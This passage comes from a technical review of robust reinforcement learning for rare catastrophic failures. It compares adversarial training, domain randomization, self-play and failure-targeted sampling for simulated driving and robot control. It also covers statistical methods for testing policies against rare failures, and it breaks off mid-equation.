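The risk term mattered more in the test with random actions. It improved the score by 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the kind of training, while the adversary improved it by 0.5 or 0.3. In normal driving, the adversary without the risk term did somewhat worse than random actions, and the other two methods that used disturbances did about as well.

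The risk term's gain of 0.9 is hard to interpret because adding the term to adversarial training made the protagonist more cautious and also made the adversary more attracted to risk. Training with only one of these changes would have shown which mattered. Making ten predictions instead of one also improved the score in the adversarial test by 1.5, even without disturbances in training.

### Disagreement is a rough measure of danger

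The variance of the predictions measures how much the ten branches disagree, which reflects a lack of data as well as danger. If an action always leads to a crash and the car has tried it many times, all ten branches predict a large loss and the variance is close to zero. This does no harm, because the low average already deters the protagonist. An action that crashes the car half the time is more of a problem. Its returns vary widely, but with enough data every branch learns the same average, so the risk term again disappears. A harmless stretch of road that the car has seldom visited can look risky because the branches still disagree about it.

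For rare crashes, though, disagreement can be a useful signal. If the car has crashed only twice in some situation, a few branches may have learned from those crashes while the rest have not. Their disagreement gives the protagonist a reason to avoid the situation and the adversary a reason to return to it and produce more data. As the data accumulate, the branches disagree less, and only their average estimate still discourages the action.

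Pan and colleagues also say that at test time the car acts on the average of its ten predictions. If the tests left out the variance term, that term could have improved the scores only by changing what the car experienced in training.

### Random actions are not domain randomization

The experiment supports the claim that a learned adversary trains a car better than random actions do. It is much weaker evidence about domain randomization, because none of the six methods varied friction, mass, steering response or the shape of the track. A fair comparison would have included a car trained with such variations for the same number of steps.

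The difference matters because random actions rarely push the car in the same direction for long. Pan and colleagues explain that a crash takes many deliberate steps in one direction. A third of the nine actions steer right, so five random interventions in a row would all steer right about once in 243 attempts, and the protagonist has ten steps to recover after each intervention. Domain randomization, however, could make a car's steering pull slightly to the right for a whole episode.

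Training with random actions hardly helped, even in tests with random actions. It scored −1.0, compared with −1.1 for training without disturbances. The disturbances may have been too weak to teach much. The result may also be noise, since the table gives no measure of variation between training runs.

The scores cannot be converted into crash rates either. Two of the averages are below −2.5, the value of a single penalty, so some episodes must have contained several penalties. An average of −0.1 would mean a catastrophe in 4% of episodes only if each episode could contain at most one. The penalty also applied to cars that were stuck but had not crashed. Reporting the best scores also favours methods that did well only briefly.

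Finally, the test adversary intervened in the same way and as often as the training adversary. When Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries, they found that a protagonist can learn to beat its own adversary and still fail against others with the same powers. The score of −0.1 with random actions is some evidence against such narrow learning, but every test used the training track.

### An adversary paid to hold back

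In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019), the adversary physically disturbed a simulated car. It could alter the steering by up to 4 degrees and the acceleration by up to 0.6 m/s², a fifth of the driving agent's limits. The car had ten seconds to reach or keep a randomly chosen lane on a straight three-lane road with no other traffic. The paper's "collision rate" is therefore the share of episodes in which the car left the road.

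They found that a zero-sum adversary almost always did best by using its full strength. Some protagonists became too cautious, others never recovered from failures early in training, and others prepared only for disturbances of maximum size. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues changed the adversary's reward from $-r$ to

$$-r+r_c$$

where $r_c$ adds 3 points per step if the steering disturbance stays below its limit and another 3 if the acceleration disturbance does. The adversary then has a reason to use only as much force as it needs.

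The experiments also used fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of its latest policy. Like a population of adversaries, this keeps the protagonist from preparing for only one attack. Combining two kinds of reward with two kinds of training gave four adversarial methods to compare with a car trained without disturbances.

Only the combination of the changed reward and fictitious self-play was clearly safer than ordinary training. A car trained this way never left the road in tests with random disturbances concentrated near the limit, or against a new adversary trained to defeat it. It was also safer, but earned slightly less reward, when the researchers slowed the steering to imitate a real test vehicle and when they changed the distance between the axles. Most of the other adversarial methods had both lower reward and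 more failures than ordinary training. Adding an adversary therefore did not reliably improve the results, even in a simple task where the adversary's strength was limited to 20%.

Under the published reward values, the successful adversary had little reason to cause a catastrophe. The protagonist can earn at most 3.5 points per step, so an adversary that stays below both limits gains at least 2.5 points for every step the car remains on the road. Forcing the car off the road earns the adversary 5 points plus one last bonus, but ends the episode. Unless the episode is nearly over, the adversary earns more by making the car drive badly without crashing. Rewarding the adversary this way is almost the opposite of Pan and colleagues' approach, and it may have made the adversary easier to learn from.

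Each test used 500 episodes, so zero failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. The baseline was trained without disturbances, so domain randomization was again not tested. The test with different axle distances would have suited domain randomization particularly well.

### A few attacks at critical moments

Real-world hazards are usually brief, such as a sensor error just as a gap in traffic closes. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, designed a method called CARRL around this brevity. In their simulation, a car turns left across traffic at a junction. The adversary alters the car's observations but not its physics. These observations consist of 26 numbers describing the car's own motion and up to six nearby vehicles.

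An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and the adversary may attack in at most five of them. At every step it receives the true situation, the car's intended action and the number of attacks it has left, then decides whether to attack. If it attacks, it picks a target acceleration, and a search procedure finds small changes to the observation that push the car's network toward choosing it. The adversary earns 1 point for a collision and nothing otherwise, while the car is also rewarded for speed, so the game is not zero-sum.

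With so few attacks, most of the car's experience is ordinary driving. CARRL therefore stores attacked and ordinary steps separately and draws half of every training batch from each. It also penalizes the protagonist if an attack changes its choice of action too much.

The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision. The attack strength is the largest change to any of the 26 numbers, on the scale of the network's input.

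| Attack strength | Ordinary training (PPO) | Training with a safety constraint (SAC-Lag) | Training against continuous attacks (DARRL) | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 3.67 | 18.33 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 82.17 | 31.83 | 51.83 | 3.67 |
| 0.05 | 87.33 | 50.50 | 57.83 | 4.40 |
| 0.07 | 90.00 | 61.33 | 65.17 | 38.67 |

The ordinary policy never crashed in tests without attacks, but it crashed in 82% of episodes when the adversary could make five small changes. The policy trained against continuous attacks crashed in 18% of episodes even without an attack, which fits the concern that constant attacks can keep a policy from learning to drive normally.

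CARRL did far better than the other methods, but its collision rate rose almost ninefold when the disturbance strength increased from 0.05 to 0.07. A designer who slightly underestimated the disturbances could therefore lose most of the benefit. Without attacks, it also drove about 15% more slowly than the ordinary policy. Slower driving leaves more time to react, and the experiment does not show how much of CARRL's safety advantage would remain at equal speed.

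In a more controlled comparison, Wei, Fan and colleagues changed only the adversary's attack budget. They trained one version of CARRL against an adversary limited to five attacks and another against an adversary that could attack at every step, then tested both under continuous attack. The five-attack version had a 26.83% lower collision rate, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. Success meant reaching the target lane without a collision, so the five-attack version must have ended more episodes without crashing or finishing the turn.

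It is unclear how far these percentages apply to real sensors. The attack is calculated from the weights of the car's network, so natural errors of the same size should seldom be as harmful. But a real sensor can miss a vehicle entirely, which is a much larger change than 0.03. The number of test episodes is also unclear. The stated design has 500 episodes for each of five training runs, but 3.67% of 2,500 is not a whole number.

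### Other drivers as adversaries

A hostile driver is easier to relate to real traffic than a hostile steering wheel. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* starts from recorded traffic scenes and lets the adversary choose the path of another vehicle. A traffic model trained on natural driving proposes several paths. The method, ADV-0, estimates the protagonist's return $\hat J$ for each one by comparing it with paths that the protagonist recently drove in the same scene. It then selects path $k$ with probability

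$$P(k)\;\propto\;e^{-\hat J_k/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the selection favours harmful paths. If two paths differ by 0.5 in estimated return, the more harmful one is about 148 times as likely to be selected at a temperature of 0.1, but 1.1 times as likely at 5. ADV-0 also updates the traffic model so that it generates harmful paths more often, and penalises it for moving too far from natural driving.

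The crash rates below are percentages of episodes, averaged over six learning algorithms with five training runs each. CAT and SAGE are earlier methods for generating dangerous traffic.

| Traffic in the test | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | ADV-0, traffic model fixed | ADV-0, traffic model updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Rule-based attacks | 31.0 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 21.7 |
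| CAT | 36.8 | 31.3 | 29.9 | 27.1 |
| SAGE | 33.9 | 30.7 | 27.0 | 26.3 |
| ADV-0 | 37.4 | 33.2 | 31.7 | 28.9 |

ADV-0 reduced crashes by about a quarter, both in recorded traffic and on average over all five tests. Crashes also fell under attacks generated by other methods, so the protagonist had not simply learned to beat its own adversary. It completed more of its route in recorded traffic, 74% compared with 69%, so it is unlikely to have avoided crashes just by driving less.

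Most of the improvement came from selecting harmful paths. Averaged over the tests, selection with a fixed traffic model lowered the crash rate from 32.0% to 25.8%, and updating the model lowered it to 24.0%. The second drop is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, but it occurred in all five tests.

Among these driving studies, the closest comparison with domain randomization comes from changing the temperature in ADV-0. At a temperature of 5, the protagonist meets paths drawn almost at random from natural traffic, and ADV-0 performs worse than at 0.1. It also performs worse when it always selects the most harmful path, probably because such an adversary overwhelms the protagonist early in training. The best setting was a randomized adversary with a strong preference for harm. This result supports Pan and colleagues for randomization of another driver's behaviour, but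 the experiment did not test randomized friction or steering.

A further test used dangerous moments from real driving logs, such as when vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of colliding. When the surrounding traffic reacted to them, cars trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 90% for cars trained on recorded traffic. However, near misses exclude collisions, so crashing more often could also lower this rate. The average shortest time to a collision, which is easier to interpret, rose from 0.59 to 0.99 seconds.

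There is also a theorem that limits how much worse the real return can be than the return against the adversary. The limit is

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of a state and $D$ is the average KL divergence between the adversary's paths and natural ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, the number in front of $V_{\max}$ is 140. $D$ would have to be below about 0.00005 for the possible loss to be smaller than the largest possible value, so the evidence for ADV-0 is mainly experimental.

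### Hard situations from ordinary drivers

An adversary may not be necessary if ordinary traffic is varied enough. In self-play, a single policy controls every vehicle and learns from all of them, so the traffic becomes more capable as the policy improves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way in Gigaflow, a simulator with up to 150 vehicles per scene. No vehicle was rewarded for harming another.

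The variety came largely from randomization. Vehicles differed in size and handling, and each had randomly drawn weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules. As a result, some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. A vehicle could not observe the weights of those around it, so it had to learn to cope with all of these driving styles.

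Scale also helped with rare situations. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, enough for an event that happens once in a million kilometres to occur about 1,600 times. Some skills, such as reliable merging around a blockage, appeared only after tens of millions of kilometres. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also discarded up to 80% of the data, keeping the moments when an action was much better or worse than the network had predicted, so more of the training went to unusual situations without anyone specifying them.

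The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 short scenes from Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic. After reviewing the collisions, the researchers blamed their policy for only five. In the rest, scripted vehicles drove into the car in ways it could not avoid, or the scene began with the car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian. The researchers judged fault themselves, but the result is still strong for a policy that had never trained on human driving or against a dedicated adversary.

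Gigaflow's success is not easy to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trained similar but smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The better policy learned from 57 years of simulated driving, compared with about 9,500 for Gigaflow, and collided in 2.20% of the Waymax scenes. Its network was also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

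Sisask and colleagues concluded that their policies, which had learned only from copies of themselves, relied too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. In 63 staged encounters, a car on a main road met one on a side road that should have given way. None ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road yielded. Two copies of a policy can safely follow this convention, but a human driver who expects priority may not yield.

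The Tartu policies still needed randomized physics to drive in CARLA, another driving simulator. They trained with hidden variation of up to 10% in how the car responded to steering and acceleration. Without it, they steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. Randomization solved the common problem of unfamiliar handling, but it could not correct mistakes in the reward. Some cars learned to pass a red light by crossing into the oncoming lane, where the simulator had no stop line and so gave no penalty.

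*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) tested self-play on a policy that drives from camera images. It compared two versions of the same network, one trained while controlling every car and one while controlling a single car. On a benchmark of reconstructed real scenes, where higher scores are better, self-play averaged 33.2 and single-car training 30.1. Self-play gained most in easy and medium scenes. In the "Extreme" scenes, where the other cars were the most adversarial, the scores were almost equal at 24.6 and 24.3.

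With a more capable network, self-play scored 21.6 in the Extreme scenes, while a network trained to imitate human driving scored 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitating policy tended to drive fast enough to escape hostile cars, whereas the self-play policy yielded to them and often got stuck. Over the whole benchmark, the self-play policy collided at much lower speeds, averaging 1.95 m/s compared with 5.27 m/s. For the same car, that is about one seventh of the kinetic energy, a difference that a score treating all collisions alike does not reflect. Still, the self-play policy's lower score in the Extreme scenes suggests that training among ordinary drivers does not fully prepare a policy for deliberately hostile ones.

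Designers can also add unusual scenes deliberately. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) criticized Gigaflow for relying on randomization alone to produce rare situations. Its simulator adds construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians to self-play, and the resulting policy ranked first on both a standard driving benchmark and one devoted to unusual interactions. With this approach, coverage depends more on the designer, who has to think of each kind of unusual scene in advance.

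### The distance to real crash rates

Most of the collision rates in these experiments are far too high to describe rare catastrophes. A Waymax scene covers less than 100 metres, so a collision in 2.20% of scenes means at least one every 4.5 km. Human drivers in the United States average about one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, or one per 24,800 km in a San Francisco estimate that counts crashes more broadly. ADV-0's 15.9% in recorded traffic is even further from these human rates. CARRL's 3.67% is for a car under deliberate attack, so it has no directly comparable rate on real roads.

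Part of the gap comes from the simulators. When Waymax replays recorded human drivers among its scripted vehicles, they have collisions that plainly did not happen in reality, in 0.61% of scenes, or at least once every 16 km. A policy with a similar collision rate could be much safer than that rate implies, or it could have serious faults that are hard to distinguish from the artificial collisions.

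Gigaflow's results show how much the choice of traffic matters. In its own simulator, with less noise and every driver set to put safety first, the policy travelled more than 3 million km between incidents. In Waymax, it collided at least once every 24 km, or once every 880 km counting only the five collisions the researchers blamed on it. Even with no collisions, the 44,097 scenes would have been too few to show that the policy matches the human record. They cover less than 4,410 km, which could show at the 95% confidence level only that the policy crashes less often than about once every 1,500 km.

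## Experiments that steer randomization toward hard environments

In the driving experiments, ADV-0 reduced crashes mainly by choosing harmful paths from those a traffic model generated. Designers can do much the same with simulated physics by keeping randomized environments but training more on the hard ones. They then need a rule for identifying which environments are hard.

To compare the rules, suppose a failure occupies 0.1% of the randomization range. Of 10,000 environments drawn uniformly, about ten contain it, and the chance that none does is one in 22,000. The fast policy from the earlier driving example returns −1,000 in those ten environments and 100 in all the others, so it averages 98.9. The cautious policy returns 90 everywhere. The fast policy therefore scores higher under plain randomization, and only one training episode in 1,000 includes the failure.

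### Training on the worst tenth

The simplest rule is to discard the environments where the policy already does well. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) drew 240 simulators at a time, ran one episode in each, and updated the policy on only the 24 episodes with the lowest returns. This approximately maximizes CVaR at the 10% level. Selecting the worst episodes from the start made learning unstable, so *EPOpt* used all 240 for the first 100 updates and only the worst 24 for the next 100.

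In the example, EPOpt would keep about 1,000 of the 10,000 environments, including the ten with the failure. The failure's share of the training data rises from 0.1% to 1%. Over the worst tenth, the fast policy averages 89, so the cautious policy now scores higher. But EPOpt hasn't produced any new examples of the failure, so the policy still has only ten to learn from, spread over about nine of the 42 batches.

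Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the method on the simulated Hopper, varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table gives returns over a grid of these settings.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 |
| All sampled environments | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 |
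| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 |

A return above 2,500 roughly means that Hopper kept moving for the whole episode without falling. By that measure, it fell in more than a quarter of the tests after plain randomization, but in only 5% to 10% after training on the worst tenth of episodes, which lowered mean return by only 5%. The worst 5% of results improved much less, even when training used only the worst 5% of episodes. EPOpt also doesn't help on every task. In Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor test, policies trained with it crashed at least as often as those trained with plain randomization.

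### Predicting returns in untested settings

Running 240 simulations to use 24 is wasteful when each simulation is slow. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, instead fitted a statistical model that predicts the return for any combination of policy and environment setting, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. Their method, ALOQ, repeats four steps:

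1. For each candidate policy, average the predicted returns over all environment settings, weighted by their real probabilities. Choose the policy with the highest average plus a bonus for uncertainty.
2. Choose the environment setting that would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average.
3. Simulate the policy in that setting and add the result to the model.
4. Find the policy that now has the best predicted average, and simulate it too in its most informative setting.

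ALOQ would not have to simulate all 10,000 environments in the example, because a few crashes in the failing region could be enough for its model to predict the rest. Because ALOQ keeps the real probabilities, it would estimate the fast policy's average at about 98.9 and still rank it above the cautious one. ALOQ corrects for overlooked rare failures, but it doesn't make the learner more averse to risk. It needs only a list of the simulator settings it can change, whereas Frank and colleagues' importance sampling needs the dangerous event to be specified in advance.

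The main tests of ALOQ used a simulated arm with three joints. In one task, the arm might be near a wall, and the pose that reached the target exactly had a 12% chance of hitting the wall. In another, some angles of the first joint had a 5% chance of breaking it. Over 20 runs, ALOQ's median cost was 8.9 on the wall task and 7.7 on the breakage task. A version that drew the environment settings at random had costs of 16.4 and 15.4, so choosing the settings roughly halved the cost. TRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, ended at 28.3 and 148.

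Paul and colleagues let TRPO continue for 10,000 simulations, but it never moved away from the poor pose it had chosen early on. They concluded that it had encountered the rare events too few times. That can't be the whole explanation, because an arm that stayed in the fragile range for 10,000 simulations would break about 500 times. Each update used only five simulations, so most updates included no breakage, and TRPO may have settled on a pose before the breakages had much effect.

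In a third task, the joint friction was unknown and too much torque could break a joint. ALOQ's policy had a very bad outcome in 0.2% of 1,000 test settings, compared with 5.5% for the version with random settings. These policies had only three numbers, though, whereas a neural network has thousands of weights. The model's computing time also grows with the cube of the number of simulations, so with ten times as many, the model takes about 1,000 times as long to compute.

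### Sampling where behaviour changes

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) trains a second learner, the sampler, to propose environments. The policy runs one episode in each proposed environment and one in a reference environment with standard settings. A separate network, the discriminator, then predicts from the policy's movements which kind of environment it was in. The sampler earns more reward when the discriminator correctly identifies the proposed environment, which means that the policy behaved differently there. The policy trains only on the proposed environments. The sampler consists of 10 or 15 small networks, and an extra term in their updates keeps them from all proposing the same environments.

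This rule can produce new examples of a failure. Once the sampler has proposed one of the ten failing environments and the policy has crashed, the discriminator can learn to recognize crashes, which raises the sampler's reward for proposing similar environments. If half of the proposals then fall in the failing region, the next 10,000 environments will contain about 5,000 failures. But the sampler is rewarded for any change in behaviour, including a car safely slowing down on a wet road, so wet roads may take up some of the training that should go to crashes.

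Mehta and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength ranged from 8 to 20. Weaker engines make landing harder. Each measurement combined five training runs with five starting positions. Policies trained with uniform randomization failed at low strengths, while those trained with the learned sampler did nearly as well as policies trained on a hand-picked range of 8 to 11. The sampler chose strengths roughly uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy had mastered them, and finally moved to weak ones.

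A second test, closer to a catastrophe, used a simulated arm with motors so weak that it sagged in some positions and could not lift itself again. Neither method's policies had trained with motors that weak, but the learned sampler led to better and more consistent results than uniform randomization. On two real arms, each method had 125 trials per setting, with five policies attempting 25 goals each. The learned sampler's policies did as well or better overall, and their results varied less. These trials measured how well the arms reached or pushed things, so they provide little evidence about rare failures.

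The rule failed in an early version of the lander experiment, in which the range began at 6 instead of 8. Below about 8, the lander almost always hit the ground too fast. The sampler concentrated on these nearly impossible environments, and the resulting policies were useless. Mehta and colleagues fixed this by narrowing the range, which was easy with a single parameter. With eight interacting parameters, a designer might not be able to tell an impossible environment from a hard one.

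### Searching a learned model of objects

Friction and engine strength are single numbers, but the shape of a mug is not. For such cases, Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, proposed a method called DRAGEN. One network compresses each training object into a short list of numbers $z$ and rebuilds the object from it. Another predicts from $z$ how badly the current policy will do. Starting from an existing object $z_0$, DRAGEN changes the numbers in small steps to increase

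$$\tilde C(z)-\lambda\,\lVert z-z_0\rVert$$

where $\tilde C$ is the predicted cost and $\lambda$ penalizes moving far from the original. It turns the result back into an object, adds that to the training set and retrains the policy. Starting with an ordinary mug, for example, it can produce one with a smaller opening. The experiments repeated the cycle 30 times.

For grasping, DRAGEN based each object's difficulty score on the lowest friction at which the robot could still lift it. An object that needs high friction is close to failing, even if every recorded grasp succeeds. In the example, if objects need increasing friction as they approach the failing 0.1% of the range, DRAGEN can follow that trend into the failing region even when no sampled object has failed.

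Ren and Majumdar compared DRAGEN with a form of domain randomization that makes objects by joining simple shapes at random. In simulation, with ten training runs per method, DRAGEN had the higher success rate on new objects. For flat shapes at a friction coefficient of 0.4, it succeeded in 68% of grasps and randomization in 63%. They then tested three policies per method on a real robot arm. The success rates, converted to counts, were as follows.

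| Training objects | 10 toy blocks | 40 common objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original set only | 22 of 30 | 101 of 120 |
| Original set plus random shapes | 24 of 30 | 108 of 120 |
| Original set plus DRAGEN's objects | 28 of 30 | 116 of 120 |

DRAGEN cut failures on common objects from 12 to 4, but these counts are small. Its objects also looked more realistic than the random shapes, so the benefit may have come from realism rather than difficulty.

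A separate experiment helps to distinguish the two. A simulated pendulum with a camera had to balance itself using a picture of a handwritten digit as its only visual guide. Ren and Majumdar trained one version on hard pictures that DRAGEN had found and another on random variations from the same kind of learned model. DRAGEN did better on all seven digits, with an average score of 0.73 against 0.68, so searching for difficulty helped modestly even when the type of model was the same. DRAGEN also bounds the worst average cost over a set of nearby distributions, but the bound applies to the predicted cost, so it doesn't cover failures that the predictor misses.

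### Starting from failures that have happened

More recent methods build training environments around failures a robot has already had. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina et al., 2025) does this for a model that predicts how a skill, such as moving a cup, will change the arrangement of objects. The robot plans with these predictions and compares them with what it sees after each skill. If they disagree, it rebuilds the scene in simulation and repeats the skill there. If the simulation matches the real outcome, the prediction was at fault, and the method generates 20 simulated scenes to correct the model. The scenes keep the relations between objects that preceded the failure, and the method chooses actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain. An extra term keeps the examples varied.

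The main simulated task was to arrange cups and other objects on a table, with 100 trials each for three, five and seven objects.

| Extra training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| None, beyond the original 40,000 skill executions | 11% |
| 2,000 more examples of the general kind | 16% |
| Randomized scenes for the failure, with a fixed action | 48% |
| Fail2Progress, 20 targeted examples | 86% |

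In the comparison between 86% and 48%, the randomized baseline also targeted the failure but kept the action fixed, so it was not ordinary domain randomization. General data barely helped, randomizing around the failure helped a lot, and choosing varied and informative actions helped further. The original model failed in 89% of trials, so the experiment concerns a common failure. It also trained a predictive model with known answers instead of using reinforcement learning.

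*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning in a similar cycle. Its robot arm is controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. After a failure, a language model watches the video and identifies the earliest cause. The system rebuilds the scene in a simulator and varies the factors related to that cause, such as the angle of a drawer, while holding unrelated ones fixed or nearly so. If the original policy succeeds in more than 70% of attempts in the rebuilt scenes, the scenes have not reproduced the problem, and the system tries again. After three such rejections, it uses broad randomization instead.

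Training begins with simulated demonstrations adapted from earlier successes, then continues with reinforcement learning in 256 parallel environments. Yu and colleagues tested four tasks, including stacking bowls and placing a block in a drawer. For each task, they ran 20 real trials in ordinary conditions and 20 in conditions where the robot had failed before.

| Training | Ordinary conditions | Failure conditions |
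|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 50 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| New human demonstrations of the failed cases | 73 of 80 | 57 of 80 |
| Broad randomization | 70 of 80 | 62 of 80 |
| F4R | 75 of 80 | 72 of 80 |

This is an unusually direct test of where to randomize, because broad randomization and F4R used the same network, training settings and amount of simulation. F4R, which randomizes around known failures, had ten more successes in 80 trials. The result is encouraging, but with so few trials, part of the difference could be chance.

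Without the demonstrations, reinforcement learning in the hard scenes raised success in the failure conditions only from 26% to 33%, because the policy almost never found a successful movement to learn from. Training on the demonstrations alone reached 84%. A method that finds hard environments may therefore also need to show the policy what to do in them.

### Failures without warning signs

All of these rules need some evidence of a failure before they can concentrate on it. If the failure in the example occupied a millionth of the range instead of a thousandth, 10,000 sampled environments would have only a 1% chance of including it. In the other 99% of cases, EPOpt would fill its worst tenth with environments that are merely difficult. The learned sampler gets no reward for moving toward the failure unless the policy already behaves differently nearby.

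ALOQ and DRAGEN can do better when performance also worsens in settings near the failure. ALOQ can select a setting for testing just because its prediction there is uncertain, but its predictions may be wrong despite low uncertainty when the failing region is narrow compared with the distance over which its model assumes returns change. DRAGEN searches in the direction of rising predicted cost, so it has no direction to follow if objects stay easy to grasp right up to the edge of the failing region.

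Methods that start from real failures avoid this problem and can even find conditions that the designer left out of the randomization range, but they only work after the robot has failed. A failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts has about a 2% chance of appearing in 20 trials. Waiting for a failure is acceptable when a robot might drop a piece of fruit, but not when a car might hit a pedestrian.

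### The cost of oversampling hard environments

If the failing environments make up half of the training instead of 0.1%, the fast policy's average falls from 98.9 to −450. The cautious policy then has the higher average, although it earns 8.9 points less per episode at the real frequencies. The designer can correct for the distorted frequencies with importance weights, which here would count each failing episode at 0.002 of its normal value, but this also restores the preference for the fast policy. A designer who considers the crash unacceptable should therefore keep the distortion or raise the penalty for crashing.

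Training on hard cases can also make a robot worse in ordinary conditions. F4R guards against this by continuing to train on the original real demonstrations. When Yu and colleagues removed those demonstrations, success fell from 94% to 85% in ordinary conditions, but only from 90% to 86% in the failure conditions. F4R also trains equally on every rebuilt failure, regardless of how often it happens or how much harm it does, so a dropped piece of fruit gets as much training as a rarer accident that breaks the robot.

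## Tests that search trained policies for rare failures

Training on past failures requires finding them first. The usual test runs the finished policy in randomly drawn conditions and counts how often it fails. If failures are rare, the policy will probably pass, even when its failure rate is too high for the job. Researchers have therefore built tests that search for failures, and some also estimate how often those failures would occur. The search often uses an adversary similar to those in adversarial training, except that the policy it attacks has stopped learning.

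### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a policy completes $n$ random episodes without failing. If its true failure rate were $\epsilon$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-\epsilon)^n$, the same expression that gave the chance of never sampling an event in training. This chance falls to 5% when

$$n\approx\frac{\ln 20}{\epsilon}\approx\frac{3}{\epsilon}.$$

A tester needs about $3/\epsilon$ failure-free episodes to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $\epsilon$. That is 3,000 episodes for a rate of one in 1,000, and three million for one in a million. If the policy fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about $4.7/\epsilon$. Retraining the policy to fix that failure produces a different policy, so strictly speaking the count has to start again.

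Uesato and colleagues' humanoid fell once every 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than the training took, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. After 10,000 episodes, there is still a 91% chance that the tester has seen none.

Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at regular intervals during training, to find the most reliable one. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never fallen, so the test could not rank those 36. If the versions shared the episodes equally, each had 10,000, which rules out only failure rates above about one in 3,300.

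A much longer test, with 160,000 episodes per version, showed that reliability had risen and fallen during training, so the last version was not a safe choice. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the learner seeing too few failures to reduce them steadily. This fits Pan and colleagues' criticism of random training, although these policies faced random starting poses rather than random physics.

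### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues' solution was to train a network that estimates $f(x)$, the probability that the policy will fail in an episode with starting conditions $x$. For the humanoid, $x$ is a standing pose, and the policy fails if the head comes within 0.7 metres of the ground. They also tested a car in TORCS, the simulator that Pan and colleagues used. There, $x$ is 12 numbers that describe the shape of the track, and the policy fails if the car hits a wall.

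The finished policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples of failure, so the network learns from earlier versions of the same policy, which failed much more often. Using their data requires no extra simulation because the training run already produced it. Along with $x$, the network receives the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions at the time.

This can work because the search uses only the order of the network's predictions. Suppose an early version of the policy falls in 10% of episodes that start from an awkward pose and 0.1% of those that start from an easy one, while the finished policy falls 1,000 times less often from both. The early falls are enough to train the network to rank the awkward pose as more dangerous. Its predictions may be too high or too low for the finished policy, but if they are all off by the same factor, their order is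 still correct.

The search draws 10,000 random poses, or 1,000 random tracks, and runs the policy only on the candidate with the highest predicted probability of failure. It repeats this until the policy fails. The candidates come from the same distribution as in random testing, so any failure the search finds could also occur in an ordinary episode. The table gives medians over five policies per task.

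| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

The search was 27 times faster on driving and 61 times faster on the humanoid, including the time to train the predictor. Drawing ten times as many candidates per episode further reduced the number of episodes, to 3 on driving and 11 on the humanoid.

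A simpler alternative is to replay the starting conditions that caused failures during training. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and it found none for one of the five policies. A policy can learn to cope with the poses it fell from and still fall from others.

Replay did not help find crashes in the driving task because the cars had trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks. Fewer than 20 training tracks could also appear in the test, and none of those caused a crash. Training on sharper turns had cut the crash rate roughly 20-fold, which is good evidence for shifting randomization toward hard environments, but the guided search still found a crash in five episodes.

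### Estimating the failure rate from a biased sample

A search that finds a failure doesn't reveal how often that failure would happen in normal use. Importance sampling, which Frank and colleagues used in training, can answer that question too. Let $P(x)$ be the real probability of starting condition $x$, and let $Q(x)$ be the probability with which the tester chooses it. The failure rate is

$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,f(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x).$$

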